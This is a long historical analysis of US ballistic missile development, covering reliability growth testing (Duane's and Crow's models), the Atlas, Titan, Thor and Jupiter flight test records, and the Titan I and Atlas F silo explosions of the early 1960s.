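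Minuteman would very probably have replaced the Atlas F within a few years even if no silo had exploded. The explosions may have sped up the decision to retire the Atlas F, but that decision is weak evidence that repairing faults after each loss had become too expensive.

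## The view that trial and error was formalized, not abandoned

A third account holds that the armed services never gave up fly-fix-fly. In this account, they moved much of it from squadrons to test sites, kept better records, added statistics and called the result reliability growth testing. Few writers argue for this view at length, and it is mostly implicit in the work of reliability engineers, who kept testing, breaking and repairing weapons while safety engineers said that approach had ended.

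An early statement of this view comes from RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. In *Reliability Assessment in the Presence of Reliability Growth*, Gross and Kamins (1967) wrote that work on rockets, and ICBMs in particular, had led to the "rediscovery" of a well-known feature of fly-fix-fly: systems become more reliable as engineers gain experience and use it to improve the design. They used the phrase without disapproval, several years after the Air Force had begun to require system safety. The phrase was therefore in use by 1967, and not only among safety engineers criticizing the past.

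The modern procedure is called test-analyze-and-fix. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council report, describes it as the Defense Department's traditional way of making weapons more reliable. Engineers run the system until something fails, trace the root cause, and change the design, manufacturing or maintenance procedure. They then test again to check that the change has removed the failure without introducing a new one. The main difference from the older practice is that engineers plan the tests and expect failures, whereas the crashes that aircraft designers learned from in 1945 were usually accidents.

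### Duane's formula

In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964), J.T. Duane of General Electric reported that several different mechanical and electromechanical systems had improved at regular, remarkably similar rates as engineers fixed them during development. According to the British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, his data covered five types of equipment, including hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine.

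Duane's measure was the cumulative mean time between failures, which is the total hours of testing so far divided by the number of failures so far. When he plotted it against test hours, with both scales logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. Writing *T* for the test hours, this means:

cumulative mean time between failures = *K* × *T*^α

*K* sets the starting level, and α is the slope of the line. If α is zero, the equipment is not improving.

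The cumulative figure is too pessimistic about the equipment as it now stands, because it still counts early failures from faults that engineers have since fixed. The current figure follows from the same formula. The number of failures so far is *T* divided by the cumulative mean, or *T*^(1−α)/*K*. Differentiating this gives the current failure rate, (1−α)/(*K* × *T*^α), and turning that upside down gives:

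current mean time between failures = cumulative mean time between failures ÷ (1 − α)

Suppose that a radar averages 20 hours between failures over its first 100 hours of testing, and that α is 0.4.

| Test hours | Failures so far | Cumulative mean (hours) | Current mean (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 126 | 210 |

Each tenfold increase in testing makes the radar about 2.5 times as reliable, so each further improvement takes more testing than the last. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and once engineers have removed them, the next fault takes longer to appear.

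Engineers treat α as a measure of how well they are running the program. NIST's *Duane plots*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, puts α between 0.3 and 0.6 for nearly all reliability improvement tests. The British manual associates 0.1 with projects that give reliability little attention and 0.6 with vigorous testing and quick repairs, and it recommends 0.4 for planning. But according to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software company's manual, engineers have no underlying theory for calculating α in advance.

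That is a practical problem, because nobody can predict α to within 0.01, and a difference that small substantially changes how much testing is needed. In an example from the British manual, engineers want to raise the mean time between failures from 60 hours to 600. They need about 9,000 hours of testing if α is 0.4, but only 7,600 if it is 0.41.

### From a graph to Army policy

Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, turned Duane's line into a probability model in 1974. In his model, failures arrive at random, at an average rate that changes with test time:

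failure rate = μβ*T*^(β−1)

Here μ sets the scale and β equals 1 − α, so the system is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if β is above 1. The average curve is the same as Duane's, but Crow's model also specifies how widely the failures should scatter around it, so engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate is and test whether the data fit the model.

In a NIST example with eight failures in 1,500 hours, simple division gives 187 hours between failures, while the model, with a slope of 0.437, gives a current value of 333 hours. Most of the difference is credit for repairs, and the estimate of that credit depends on the timing of only eight failures.

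The Defense Department first published a handbook on these methods, MIL-HDBK-189, in February 1981 and issued new versions in 2009 and 2011. The 2011 edition, *Reliability Growth Management*, is "for guidance only", but in June of that year the Army told the managers of its largest programs to put reliability growth curves into their plans and contracts. The military had adopted a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969, and still went on to write these rules for trial and error.

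A planning curve reproduced by the National Research Council shows how far the formalization went. The system has to average 65 hours between mission failures, so the planners aim for 81 hours in the operational test to leave a margin for bad luck. They aim for 90 hours at the end of development testing because they expect operational testing to reveal faults that the developers' tests missed.

### Missiles that fly only once

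Time between failures is a poor measure of a missile's reliability, because a missile flies once and either succeeds or fails. *Reliability Growth During a Development Testing Program* (Barlow and Scheuer, 1964) describes a model for such cases from a textbook by Lloyd and Lipow. In the simplest version, a missile has a single fault. If a flight succeeds, the engineers change nothing. If it fails, they attempt a repair, which may not work.

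Let *p* be the chance that the fault ruins a flight, and *a* the chance that a repair works. Each flight then has a chance of *pa* of leading to the fault's removal, so the chance that flight number *n* succeeds is:

1 − *p*(1 − *pa*)^(*n*−1)

If a fault ruins half of all flights and half of the repairs work, the first flight has a 50 percent chance of success, the fifth 84 percent and the tenth 96 percent. If the fault ruins only one flight in 1,000, there is a 95 percent chance that it remains in the design after 100 flights.

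Real programs have many faults, and engineers fly missiles in batches, so statisticians fitted curves to the success rate of each batch. The resulting estimates could be imprecise. In a worked example by Barlow and Scheuer, 35 of 54 tests succeed, or 65 percent. Allowing for the repairs raises the estimate for the final version to 79 percent, but the lowest value they can support with 95 percent confidence is 54 percent.

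Gross and Kamins tried several formulas on simulated test programs of 72 launches each. Two of the three they compared in detail predicted much too high a reliability when actual reliability leveled off at 70 percent. To choose the right formula, engineers needed a rough idea of where reliability would level off, which was part of what the tests were meant to find out.

In 1964 Space Technology Laboratories, which had directed the technical work on the Air Force's missiles, studied the flight tests of nine rocket programs, including four Air Force missiles, and found substantial reliability growth in all nine. The company had some reason to welcome this result, but it also made forecasts that others could check. Using only the early Minuteman launches, it predicted the results of the next two years of tests, and Gross and Kamins report that the prediction held within narrow limits. They could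 check its forecasts for only two other Air Force systems. One forecast was excellent, though simply leaving out the early launches would have worked just as well. The other was quite inaccurate, but they considered that program unusual.

Minuteman is probably the best single piece of evidence for this account. It was the first weapon with a formal system safety program in its contract, yet its contractors also measured how much they learned from failures. *A "Case" History in the Minuteman Reliability Program* (Hoesel and Hurt, 1964) cited reliability growth curves as part of the proof that the approach of one supplier, Allison, had worked. The Air Force used both advance analysis and trial and error on the same missile.

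### How well the formal version has worked

The later reliability record is poor. Between 2006 and 2011 the Pentagon's testing office reported to Congress on 52 major systems. According to the National Research Council, half of them missed their reliability thresholds, and all of them went into full production anyway. The council called the Pentagon's strategy "predominantly unsuccessful" and contrasted it with that of commercial companies, which it said usually made a product reliable in the early design instead of relying on long tests of the finished system. In many of the deficient programs, the first round of tests produced so many failures that further testing was unlikely to make the design reliable enough.

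These results do not show how well test-analyze-and-fix works when people do it properly. The National Research Council also reports that the Pentagon and the armed services lost much of their reliability engineering expertise in the 1990s and canceled or stopped updating some of their guidance. The government tended to commit to large purchases before faults became evident, which gave contractors less reason to fix them.

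The council was more sceptical of the forecasts. It accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions held, for tracking progress. It did not support using them for prediction without thorough validation, and it expected that validation would usually show them failing beyond "the very near future". The successful Minuteman forecast is an exception, but it comes from only one program.

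In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, NASA engineer Harry Jones questioned whether the growth lasts as long as Duane's formula implies. He examined 14 sets of failure data, nearly all from military handbooks. Four showed no growth. In most of the others, the failure rate fell quickly over the first half-dozen or so failures and then stayed roughly constant. This was true even of the 56 failures that Crow had used to illustrate reliability growth. Jones took each starting rate from the first failure in the set, which depends heavily on luck, so his count of programs with and without growth is rough.

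His broader point is sound, because a cumulative average can keep rising long after engineers have stopped improving anything. Suppose a machine fails five times in its first 50 hours, and engineers fix those five faults. After that it fails once every 50 hours, however long they test it. The cumulative mean is about 17 hours at hour 100 and 42 hours at hour 1,000. A line through those two points has a slope of 0.4, the value the British manual recommends for planning. Duane's formula would then put the current mean at 69 hours, although it has been 50 since hour 50.

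### When the formula applies

Growth calculations are only useful if engineers can do several things:

- They notice each failure and record it.
- They still have a machine, a crew and a program after it happens.
- They see enough failures to fit a curve.
- They find the true cause.
- They fix it without creating a new fault.

The early missile programs did not always meet these conditions. Unrecorded changes, like the new voltage in Johnson's example, could hide the cause of a failure. Barlow and Scheuer's method does not assume a particular growth curve, but it still relies on the assumption that changes never make the system worse.

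The test conditions also have to stay much the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a system tested first in the cold and then in the heat. Engineers may fix every fault that appears in the cold and still see reliability fall in the next test, because heat brings out different faults. A rising reliability curve therefore applies only to the conditions they tested in.

### A catastrophe that has not happened yet

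Suppose the radar in the earlier example also has a fault that starts a fatal fire once every 10,000 hours, on average. After 1,000 hours of testing, there is about a 90 percent chance that no fire has occurred. The engineers see a steadily rising curve and a current mean of 84 hours between failures. If the armed services then buy 100 of these radars and run each for 1,000 hours a year, they can expect about ten fatal fires annually.

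Even if the engineers found the fire fault, fixing it would barely change the curve. With a mean of 84 hours between failures, the radar fails about 120 times in 10,000 hours, and the fire is one of those failures. Removing it would raise the mean by less than an hour. Duane's formula counts a broken indicator lamp and a fatal fire equally, unless someone decides to count them separately.

If the engineers count fires separately, they have none, and they cannot fit a curve to zero events. Testing for 1,000 hours without a fire can show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fires happen less often than about once in 330 hours. To show that they happen less often than once in 10,000 hours, the engineers would need about 30,000 hours of testing without one.

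A strict count of equipment failures would miss some dangers, such as a pilot retracting the landing gear on the runway by mistake, because no part fails. In *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) criticized an expert panel for confusing reliability with safety in this way. The panel had reviewed problems with the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, and recommended better reliability followed by "extensive test/fix/test in challenging environments". The recommendation is also evidence for the account Leveson rejects, since experts were still prescribing trial and error for a military aircraft decades after the Pentagon had made system safety mandatory.

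The account is therefore right that trial and error survived, but system safety was more than a new name for it. Engineers kept trial and error for failures they could tolerate repeatedly. For a silo explosion or an unintended launch, they needed to find the cause before the first one happened, and they could not do that with growth curves.

### Why it works for airliners

Leveson considers fly-fix-fly "very effective" for nuclear power plants as well as airliners, because the designs of both change slowly.

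Airlines also fly enough hours to find rare faults. If 1,000 similar airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, a fault that appears once in a million hours will appear about three times a year.

Neither aviation nor nuclear power relies on fly-fix-fly alone. Aircraft manufacturers identify hazards, trace them to particular components and set a reliability target for each one. They then add backups so the aircraft can survive a failure. Nuclear plants have several independent barriers and can usually shut down when something goes wrong. These protections prevent many accidents and make trial and error safer, because engineers can learn from a failed pump or a reactor shutdown without anyone being hurt.

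The lessons still have to reach the right people. In 1979, a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Herman Dieckamp, president of the utility that ran the plant, said that weaknesses in the "experience feedback loop" had contributed significantly to the accident. Similarly, a baggage door on a DC-10 airliner failed near Windsor, Ontario, before the same kind of failure brought down another DC-10 near Paris. Investigators had the information they needed after the first failure, but the repairs that followed did not prevent the second.

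Fly-fix-fly also becomes less effective when airliners change quickly. Leveson writes that accident rates rose on aircraft with new electronic controls and cockpit displays, and that pilots began to make different kinds of errors. She gives no figures, so the size and duration of the effect are hard to judge. But her reasoning matches how engineers plot reliability over time. According to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a major redesign partly creates a new piece of equipment, and engineers have to set a new starting point for the plot.

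## Whether trial and error was failing in flight tests

Engineers kept redesigning the first American ballistic missiles throughout their flight tests. If fly-fix-fly was failing anywhere, the tests at Cape Canaveral, Florida, between 1957 and 1961 should show it. The same faults would have kept returning, and missiles would have succeeded no more often in the third year than in the first.

### How the Air Force arranged the tests

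Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command and Control*, part of its May 1964 history of the missile program, explains how planners chose what to fly. They rejected building a separate test vehicle for each subsystem, such as guidance or the engines, because earlier programs had shown that some problems appear only when the subsystems work together. They also considered flying the complete missile from the start, but that meant waiting for the slowest subsystem to be ready. Atlas also had more than 10,000 major parts, so if it blew up after a few seconds, the engineers would struggle to work out which one had failed.

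Atlas planners started with the design of the finished missile, removed components until they had the simplest version that could fly, and then added the components back a few at a time. Series A had booster engines, a dummy nose cone and no working guidance, and engineers expected it to fly only 460 nautical miles. Series B added another engine and working guidance, for flights of 3,000 miles. Series C had better guidance and was to fly 4,500 miles. Series D, the first version built for use in war, was to fly 5,500 miles.

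This plan makes the success rates hard to compare. According to the magazine, a flight was satisfactory if it met the requirements for that test. A Series A missile that fell into the sea after 460 miles, as planned, therefore counted as satisfactory, just like a Series D missile that flew 12 times as far. A program could make steady progress without its success rate rising.

### The record

Most of the detail on individual flights comes from two companion chapters by Air Force historian Mark Cleary, *The Atlas Ballistic Missile Program* and *The TITAN Ballistic Missile Program*. Cleary judges flights by how many of their test objectives they met, though his wording varies. Strategic Air Command, which operated the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, counts complete successes, partial successes and failures for Atlas D and Titan I in its *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988* (1990).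 *History*, the program history of Jupiter, which the Army developed, uses the same three grades.

The figures for Thor are the weakest because they leave out the early launches. In July 1961 General Schriever told Congress that Thor had succeeded in 23 of 26 attempts after the "shakedown period".

| Missile and series | Period | Flights | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
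| Atlas A | June 1957–June 1958 | 8 | at least 2 | unknown | at least 2 |
| Atlas B | July 1958–February 1959 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Atlas C | December 1958–August 1959 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Atlas D | April 1959–January 1961 | 49 | 35 | 8 | 6 |
| Atlas E (first four) | October 1960–February 1961 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Thor (first three series) | from January 1957 | 17 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Thor (after "shakedown") | to July 1961 | 26 | 23 | not separated | 3 |
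| Jupiter A | September 1955–June 1958 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Jupiter | 1957–February 1960 | 29 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Titan I, Lot A | February–May 1959 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Titan I, Lot B | August 1959–February 1960 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Titan I, Lot C | December 1959–April 1960 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Titan I, Lot G | February–June 1960 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Titan I, all lots | February 1959–January 1962 | 47 | 34 | 9 | 4 |

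Cleary gives no result for four of the Series A flights. The Series C figures follow from his totals for early 1959. The two partial successes in Titan's Lot C were flights that had trouble with the second stage. Jupiter A was the Redstone, an older Army missile used to test Jupiter's components.

Atlas D, Titan I and Jupiter ended up with similar records. For each missile, between 71 and 76 percent of flights succeeded completely, and between 7 and 12 percent failed outright.

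### Atlas

The first Atlas lifted off on 11 June 1957. About 24 seconds later its engines lost thrust. The missile looped a couple of times, and the range safety officer destroyed it less than a minute after liftoff. The flight still met some of its objectives for the airframe and the launch system, which was useful because advocates of a rival design had feared that Atlas's thin, inflated body would not withstand the forces of launch.

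On 25 September the second Atlas lost power after about 32 seconds. Cleary attributes this to a faulty liquid oxygen regulator but gives no cause for the first loss, so it is unclear whether the two missiles had the same fault. The third and fourth flights succeeded, but engine trouble soon returned. On 19 July 1958 the first Series B missile lost thrust at 43 seconds and exploded. On 18 September another missile's turbopump, which forces propellant into the engine, failed at 84 seconds.

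This is what fly-fix-fly tends to look like when a machine has many faults in the same place. Engineers remove one cause, and another produces much the same symptom. The losses did at least come later in each flight. In the five Series A and B failures that Cleary times, the trouble came at 24, 32, 43, 84 and 109 seconds. (The four Series A flights without a result might break the pattern.)

The worst period was the first half of 1959, when only two of eight Atlas flights were highly successful and the other six missed most of their objectives. The first three Series D missiles, the version the Air Force was about to deploy, all exploded within three minutes of launch. Cleary says these results delayed the missile's entry into service by 60 days.

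The next six months were much better. Of 12 test flights, nine went very well and three met some of their objectives. Luck probably does not explain the difference. If the 11 good flights of 1959 had been distributed at random among the year's 20, the first eight would have included two or fewer of them only about one time in 25. Cleary's wording may exaggerate the recovery a little, however, because an autumn flight that "met some" of its objectives may also have missed most of them, which is how he describes the spring failures.

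The Air Force put the Atlas missile into service before it had a long run of successful flights. By 11 August 1959, the Series D model had exploded three times and flown well twice. On 9 September, a Strategic Air Command crew launched one from Vandenberg, and the command's chief, General Thomas Power, declared Atlas operational. By the end of October, one was on alert with a nuclear warhead. Test flights of the same model continued at Cape Canaveral for another 15 months.

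### Titan I

Titan I's first four flights, between February and May 1959, met nearly all their objectives. But four successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a missile with a 50% chance of success on each flight would still have a 1 in 16 chance of four successes in a row.

The fifth missile, the first of Lot B, was building up thrust on its pad on 14 August when the explosive bolts that held it down fired too early. As it rose, a cable to the ground equipment sent an abort signal, and the controls automatically shut down the engines. The missile fell back through its launcher and exploded. On 12 December the first Lot C missile had been flying for about four seconds when its destruct charge, meant to destroy the missile if it strayed, ruptured the fuel tank. The second stage fell onto the pad and exploded.

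In both accidents a protective device destroyed the missile. The automatic shutdown in August apparently worked as its designers intended, and it would probably have done no harm if the bolts had still been holding the missile down. But the missile was already in the air, and ground equipment could still turn off its engines. The engineers learned of this interface hazard from the loss of the missile.

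Cleary does not describe the repairs, but neither fault recurs in his account of the next 11 flights, which runs to June 1960. The second Lot B missile met all its objectives on 2 February 1960. Lot C took longer to fix. Its second missile exploded 52 seconds after liftoff, the next two had second-stage problems, and the fifth and last reached its target area in the South Atlantic on 28 April.

The repairs to the launch pads also took time. The pad damaged in August did not launch another missile until February.

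### Thor and Jupiter

Thor had a worse start. The Air Force wanted a first launch within a year of beginning the program, so it borrowed the engine, guidance system and nose cone from Atlas. Tests began on 25 January 1957. One missile burned on its pad before launch, and no test succeeded until 20 September. Even so, by June 1959 the Air Force had handed the first operational squadron to the British.

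Schriever's count of 23 successes in 26 attempts shows that Thor became fairly reliable. But he chose where the "shakedown period" ended after seeing the results, which makes the record look better, and his count leaves out the failures during that period. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports only nine Thor failures in 140 launches by April 1964. The same passage puts the hundredth launch in October 1960 and is mostly about satellites, so the 140 probably includes only space launches.

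Jupiter's outright failures were rare. In one loss described in *History*, the missile flew normally for 70 seconds, then swung more and more widely, up and down and from side to side, until it broke up at 93 seconds. The engineers had packed it with instruments, so they located the fault immediately. The cause was probably sloshing propellant, which often produces growing swings like these. The usual fix is to put baffles inside the tanks. Only seven of Jupiter's 29 flights fell short of complete success, so the fault cannot have returned often.

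The Army had done much of its learning before these flights. It had already flown 25 Jupiter A tests and three more missiles to test how a nose cone would survive re-entry. Counting these 28 flights, Jupiter took 57 to develop, not 29. The Army had also tested nearly every part exhaustively on the ground, so *History* calls the development flights a "refinement". It also claims that the Army could have used Jupiter in war in 1958, and possibly in 1957. This seems generous, because the first successful launch of a Jupiter in its operational form came in January 1959. The Army was also competing with the Air Force's Thor, so it had reason to make its own missile look good.

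### Whether the missiles improved

The second ten Atlas flights were not clearly more successful than the first ten. The first ten included three successes, three failures and the four flights without a result, so between three and seven succeeded. Between five and seven of the second ten succeeded, but the exact number is uncertain because Cleary does not date every flight in early 1959. These figures alone do not show that the engineers learned much from trial and error.

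But the second ten flights included missiles from Series B and Series C, which had new equipment and had to fly much farther. Improvement is easier to see within a single design. The first three Series D missiles all exploded. Strategic Air Command counted six Series D failures in total, so at most three of the other 46 flights failed. When the Air Force moved on to Series E, which had stronger engines and a new guidance system, the first three flights also failed. The fourth succeeded in February 1961, and by May the missile had shown that it could meet all its main objectives.

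The first Series F flight, in August 1961, went well. Then one missile's guidance failed on 12 December, the pumps of one engine malfunctioned on another eight days later, and a third missile exploded on 9 April 1962. The first Series F missile went on alert in August 1962, less than four months after the explosion. Each new model of Atlas brought new faults, and the Air Force was deploying missiles while engineers were still finding the faults.

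Titan I improved in a different way: outright failures became rarer, but complete successes did not become more common. Three of its first eight flights ended in explosions. Strategic Air Command counts only four failures among all 47 flights, so at most one of the other 39 failed outright. Complete successes made up 12 of the first 17 flights and, if Cleary and Strategic Air Command used similar standards, 22 of the last 30, or a little over 70 percent in each case. The rate did not rise partly because later flights attempted more, including a new guidance system and the release of ten decoys.

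Engineers could also learn only so much from flying. Johnson's 13 Atlas D failures, which probably include partial successes, came mostly from personnel errors and random part failures. Correcting a design flaw on the drawings should fix it in every later missile, but a technician's mistake can happen again on the next missile, however many have already flown.

Engineers carried some lessons from one missile to the next. On the first Minuteman flight, in February 1961, the Air Force tested every stage and system at once, which planners had thought unwise for Atlas, and everything worked. The first launch from a silo, that August, ended in an explosion because the second stage ignited too early, but a second attempt in November succeeded. Solid fuel made Minuteman simpler, so experience with Atlas and Titan was only part of the reason for its success.

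### Missiles in the hands of their crews

Contractors ran the development flights, with Air Force specialists supervising. Missiles at operational bases had often stood there for months, in the care of airmen who had not built them. A missile could therefore do well in development and still perform badly in service.

In 1960 the Air Force began taking missiles from operational units and launching them from Vandenberg, which it called confidence firings. The first was a Thor flown back from a British squadron, and it launched successfully that June. British crews also launched 12 Thors for training, and Italian crews launched six Jupiters. According to Strategic Air Command, the first and last launches in both series succeeded, but that is weak evidence of how the launches in between went.

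The number of Atlas launches is more revealing than their results. Strategic Air Command launched one Atlas D in 1959, seven in 1960 and two in 1961, so it had at most ten launches of its own to judge the missile by when it finished putting its Atlas D squadrons on alert. The pace then rose to 15 launches in 1962 and 17 in 1963. But in 1963 the command launched only two of the silo-based Atlas F missiles. Even if both succeeded, a missile that worked only half the time would have a one-in-four chance of doing as well. This makes it easier to understand why General Wheeler doubted, in late 1964, that the Atlas F could prove its reliability before it was retired.

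In March 1963 the command ran a more realistic test called Tall Tree. Operational crews and maintenance staff launched five operational Atlas D and F missiles from Vandenberg to show they could carry out a wartime launch order. The command reported that the exercise generally did not achieve its purpose, mainly because the launch site was too unlike combat conditions. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the missiles flew badly.

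Inspections at the bases give a clearer sign of trouble. In April 1963 an Atlas E squadron in Washington State became the first missile squadron to pass a formal readiness inspection, more than three and a half years after Power had declared Atlas operational. Inspectors examined Titan I and Atlas D squadrons the same month, and evidently neither passed. No squadron successfully exercised all its alert missiles during an inspection until December, when a Minuteman squadron did. These inspections tested crews and ground equipment as well as missiles, and did not include any launches.

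Atlas and Titan therefore probably performed worse in service than in development, but these figures cannot show by how much.

### What the flights left untested

Trial and error was working as a way to make missiles fly. Leveson's description of missiles that blew up frequently fits the flight tests of 1957 to early 1960, but explosions were already becoming less common while the Air Force still relied on trial and error, before it required system safety on its missiles. The engineers learned slowly and had setbacks with each new model, but once they identified a fault in one flight, it seldom destroyed another missile of the same design.

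Test flights could not reveal dangers on the ground. A successful flight from an open pad did not show engineers what might go wrong when an Atlas F crew drained a missile after a rehearsal, or what a leak might do in an enclosed silo. The Air Force completed the Atlas development flights at the end of 1962, and the first of the four Atlas F silo explosions happened in June 1963.

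## Whether testing parts separately missed the dangers between them

A missile silo held kerosene, liquid oxygen, diesel generators, electrical wiring and a lift in one concrete shaft. Each could pass its own test and still be dangerous next to the others. Between December 1960 and May 1964, explosions wrecked or damaged two Titan I silos and four Atlas F silos, none of them during a launch.

Analysis of the whole system might have revealed such dangers in advance, but almost any accident looks predictable in hindsight. A fairer standard is whether an engineer who had the drawings and procedures, but had never heard of the accident, would have found the danger by asking ordinary questions, such as what else loses power when a crew opens a switch or what lies below a valve.

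### How crews rehearsed a launch

The fullest account of the silo accidents is Simpson's *LOX and RP-1* (2006), an article for an association of Air Force missile veterans. Much of it comes from *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964), the record of hearings held by the Senate Armed Services Committee. Air Force officers and contractors testified at those hearings, so the findings are mostly the Air Force's own.

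Crews practised with a propellant loading exercise, which on the Atlas F went like this:

1. The missile stood at the bottom of the silo with 12,000 gallons of kerosene on board. The liquid oxygen waited in insulated tanks nearby, because at −297°F it boils away too quickly to stay in a missile.
2. The crew pumped the oxygen into the missile through a pipe that joined the launch platform at its base.
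3. The platform rose, which pulled the pipe connections apart, and carried the missile more than 100 feet to the surface. A loaded missile and its platform weighed over 550,000 pounds.
4. The crew simulated a launch, lowered the missile and drained the oxygen back into the silo's tanks, which took about 45 minutes.

The Titan I routine was similar. Its countdown took about 14 minutes, including a little over two for the lift, according to a collection of articles by the historian David Stumpf (Air Force Historical Foundation, 2025).

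A successful launch never includes lowering the missile, so designers who thought mainly about firing it could easily neglect that step. But crews had to lower the missile in every rehearsal.

As a precaution, the Air Force never allowed kerosene, oxygen and a warhead on a missile together during a rehearsal. Titan I crews usually removed the kerosene. Atlas crews removed the warhead instead, because the missile's thin tanks collapsed unless propellant or gas pressure held them in shape. None of the Atlas missiles that exploded was carrying a warhead, but the rule left their crews working with the more explosive combination of kerosene and oxygen.

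### The falling Titan and the blocked vent

One Titan I silo at Vandenberg was meant to confirm that the pieces of ground equipment were compatible with each other, according to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*. On the evening of 3 December 1960, a crew was lowering a missile full of kerosene and oxygen when it fell to the bottom of the silo and exploded. Outrocket's *Mk.4 REV*, an entry in a list of launches, gives the date as 4 December because it uses Universal Time. Other accounts give 12 December, perhaps by confusion with the Titan that exploded on its pad in Florida on that date in 1959.

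Simpson blames a failed brake, while Outrocket reports only that the elevator collapsed. An Air Force safety handbook describes what seems to be the same accident, involving a silo lift whose designers had planned its counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile. That explanation is compatible with Simpson's. A motor works against the missile's weight on the way up, but the brakes have to hold back that weight all the way down, so a lift designed only for raising a fuelled missile might well have inadequate brakes.

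If the handbook is right, an engineer could have found this danger without hindsight. Crews could not add oxygen once the missile had left the silo, so they had to launch it soon or lower it again. Any launch called off at the last minute would leave a full missile at the top of the lift. Even if the lift was well designed and the brake simply broke, an engineer could have asked beforehand what would hold the missile if the brake failed.

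Trial and error also partly worked here. The accident destroyed a missile and wrecked a silo that the Air Force never repaired, but it injured nobody and happened at a test site more than a year before the first Titan I went on alert.

The explosion that destroyed a Titan I and damaged its silo at Chico, California, on 24 May 1962 is harder to judge. *Cold War relics* (Pollard, 2013) reports that the Air Force blamed a blocked vent and a blocked valve, but does not explain what blocked them. Boiling oxygen must be vented, so oxygen gas may have built up until something ignited.

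A 1963 Air Force design note describes a similar explosion in an unnamed silo, where investigators suspected that material in the oxygen vent shaft was unsafe near oxygen. The silo may have been Chico, but the one in the note was put out of operational use, whereas the Air Force had repaired Chico and put it into service by March 1963. An engineer could have asked what would happen if the vent became blocked, but without knowing what blocked it, we cannot tell whether the answer would have prevented the explosion.

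### Four Atlas F silos

Strategic Air Command at first wanted ten rehearsals in a row on each missile, then settled for two consecutive successes. Later in 1963 it required a rehearsal at least every 90 days. If squadrons kept to that schedule, 71 Atlas F missiles would have gone through about 290 rehearsals a year. Four silos exploded in slightly less than a year, which at that rate is roughly one explosion for every 70 rehearsals. The crews in the four accidents had each run only two or three rehearsals before, so they could hardly have learned of the danger from their own experience.

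The problem that caused the loss began during loading in only one of the four cases, although Air Force Global Strike Command attributes all four to explosions "during fueling operations".

On 1 June 1963, the crew at a missile site of Walker Air Force Base, New Mexico, held the first rehearsal there since the contractor had handed over the site the previous autumn. They loaded, raised and lowered the missile successfully. About 12 minutes after the oxygen began to drain, an indicator showed that the drain valve had partly closed. The indicator returned to normal, then changed again. Technicians went to look, but pressure in the silo held the last door shut. A television camera showed sparks, and about a minute later the power failed and the silo exploded.

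The board found two possible causes. Oil or a similar contaminant may have been in the oxygen, or broken bolts may have let part of a filter move and rub until it started a fire. Contamination was foreseeable. Crews had to keep everything near the oxygen extremely clean, but nobody had to test the oxygen itself at the site. An engineer who asked how the crew knew the oxygen was clean would have found the gap. The loose filter would have been harder to predict. Because the board could not choose between the two causes, the Air Force could not be sure that its new precaution, sampling the oxygen, would prevent another explosion.

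**Walker, 13 February 1964.** This accident happened during an inspection by Strategic Air Command, and it had the longest chain of causes:

1. As the platform rose and the pipes parted, between 5 and 50 gallons of kerosene spilled into the silo from a line that should have been empty.
2. The missile reached the surface, and the inspectors counted the rehearsal as a success and left. The crew kept the missile up while it investigated the spill.
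3. The squadron commander had the crew switch off the "nonessential" electrical circuit. It powered the cooling pumps for the diesel generators, the main exhaust fan and the pump for the fire-fighting fog system.
4. The running generator overheated. Kerosene vapor mixed with its hot exhaust and caught fire.
5. The fire burned through wiring, and the damage caused the missile's main oxygen valve to open.
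6. Oxygen poured out, and the silo exploded about half an hour after the crew had switched off the circuit.

The board blamed both the commander's order and the design of the wiring panel and fuel drain line. The order had seemed sensible to the people there. *579th SMS* (Kane, 1999), a recollection by a technician on the crew, explains that the crew wanted to cut power to electrical outlets that might spark. No emergency checklist covered the situation, and nobody knew everything else the switch would turn off. They also could not simply lower the missile and drain it, because spilled kerosene might have contaminated the oxygen pipes.

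Kane had heard a different explanation for the open valve, that vapor exploded in a ventilation duct after the fan stopped and flying metal cut the wires. He was writing 35 years later and called it speculation, so the board's version is more reliable. In both versions, damaged wiring released the oxygen.

Predicting one or two of the six steps would have been enough to break the chain. No engineer would have predicted all six, but several were easy to find. The wiring diagram would have shown that the "nonessential" circuit included the cooling and fire-fighting pumps. Engineers could also have asked the obvious question of whether a damaged wire could open the oxygen valve. The Air Force later had crews drain the fuel line by hand for 20 minutes beforehand, and engineers designed a valve to stop the leak.

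A crew at a Walker silo held a rehearsal on 9 March 1964, after all seven earlier rehearsals there had failed. The platform stopped after rising about three feet and would not go back down. An alarm indicated high oxygen in the silo, so the commander of a second crew, which was evaluating the first, decided to keep the missile's boil-off valve closed to avoid releasing more oxygen. Technicians went in to repair the lift.

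Meanwhile the oxygen in the missile kept boiling. After well over an hour the pressure passed 30 pounds per square inch, and the valve opened automatically. It threw out very cold liquid oxygen, which struck the steel cables holding the platform. The cables broke, and the loaded missile dropped three feet. The fall ruptured the wall between its kerosene and oxygen tanks. The explosions that followed injured nobody because the technicians had already left the silo.

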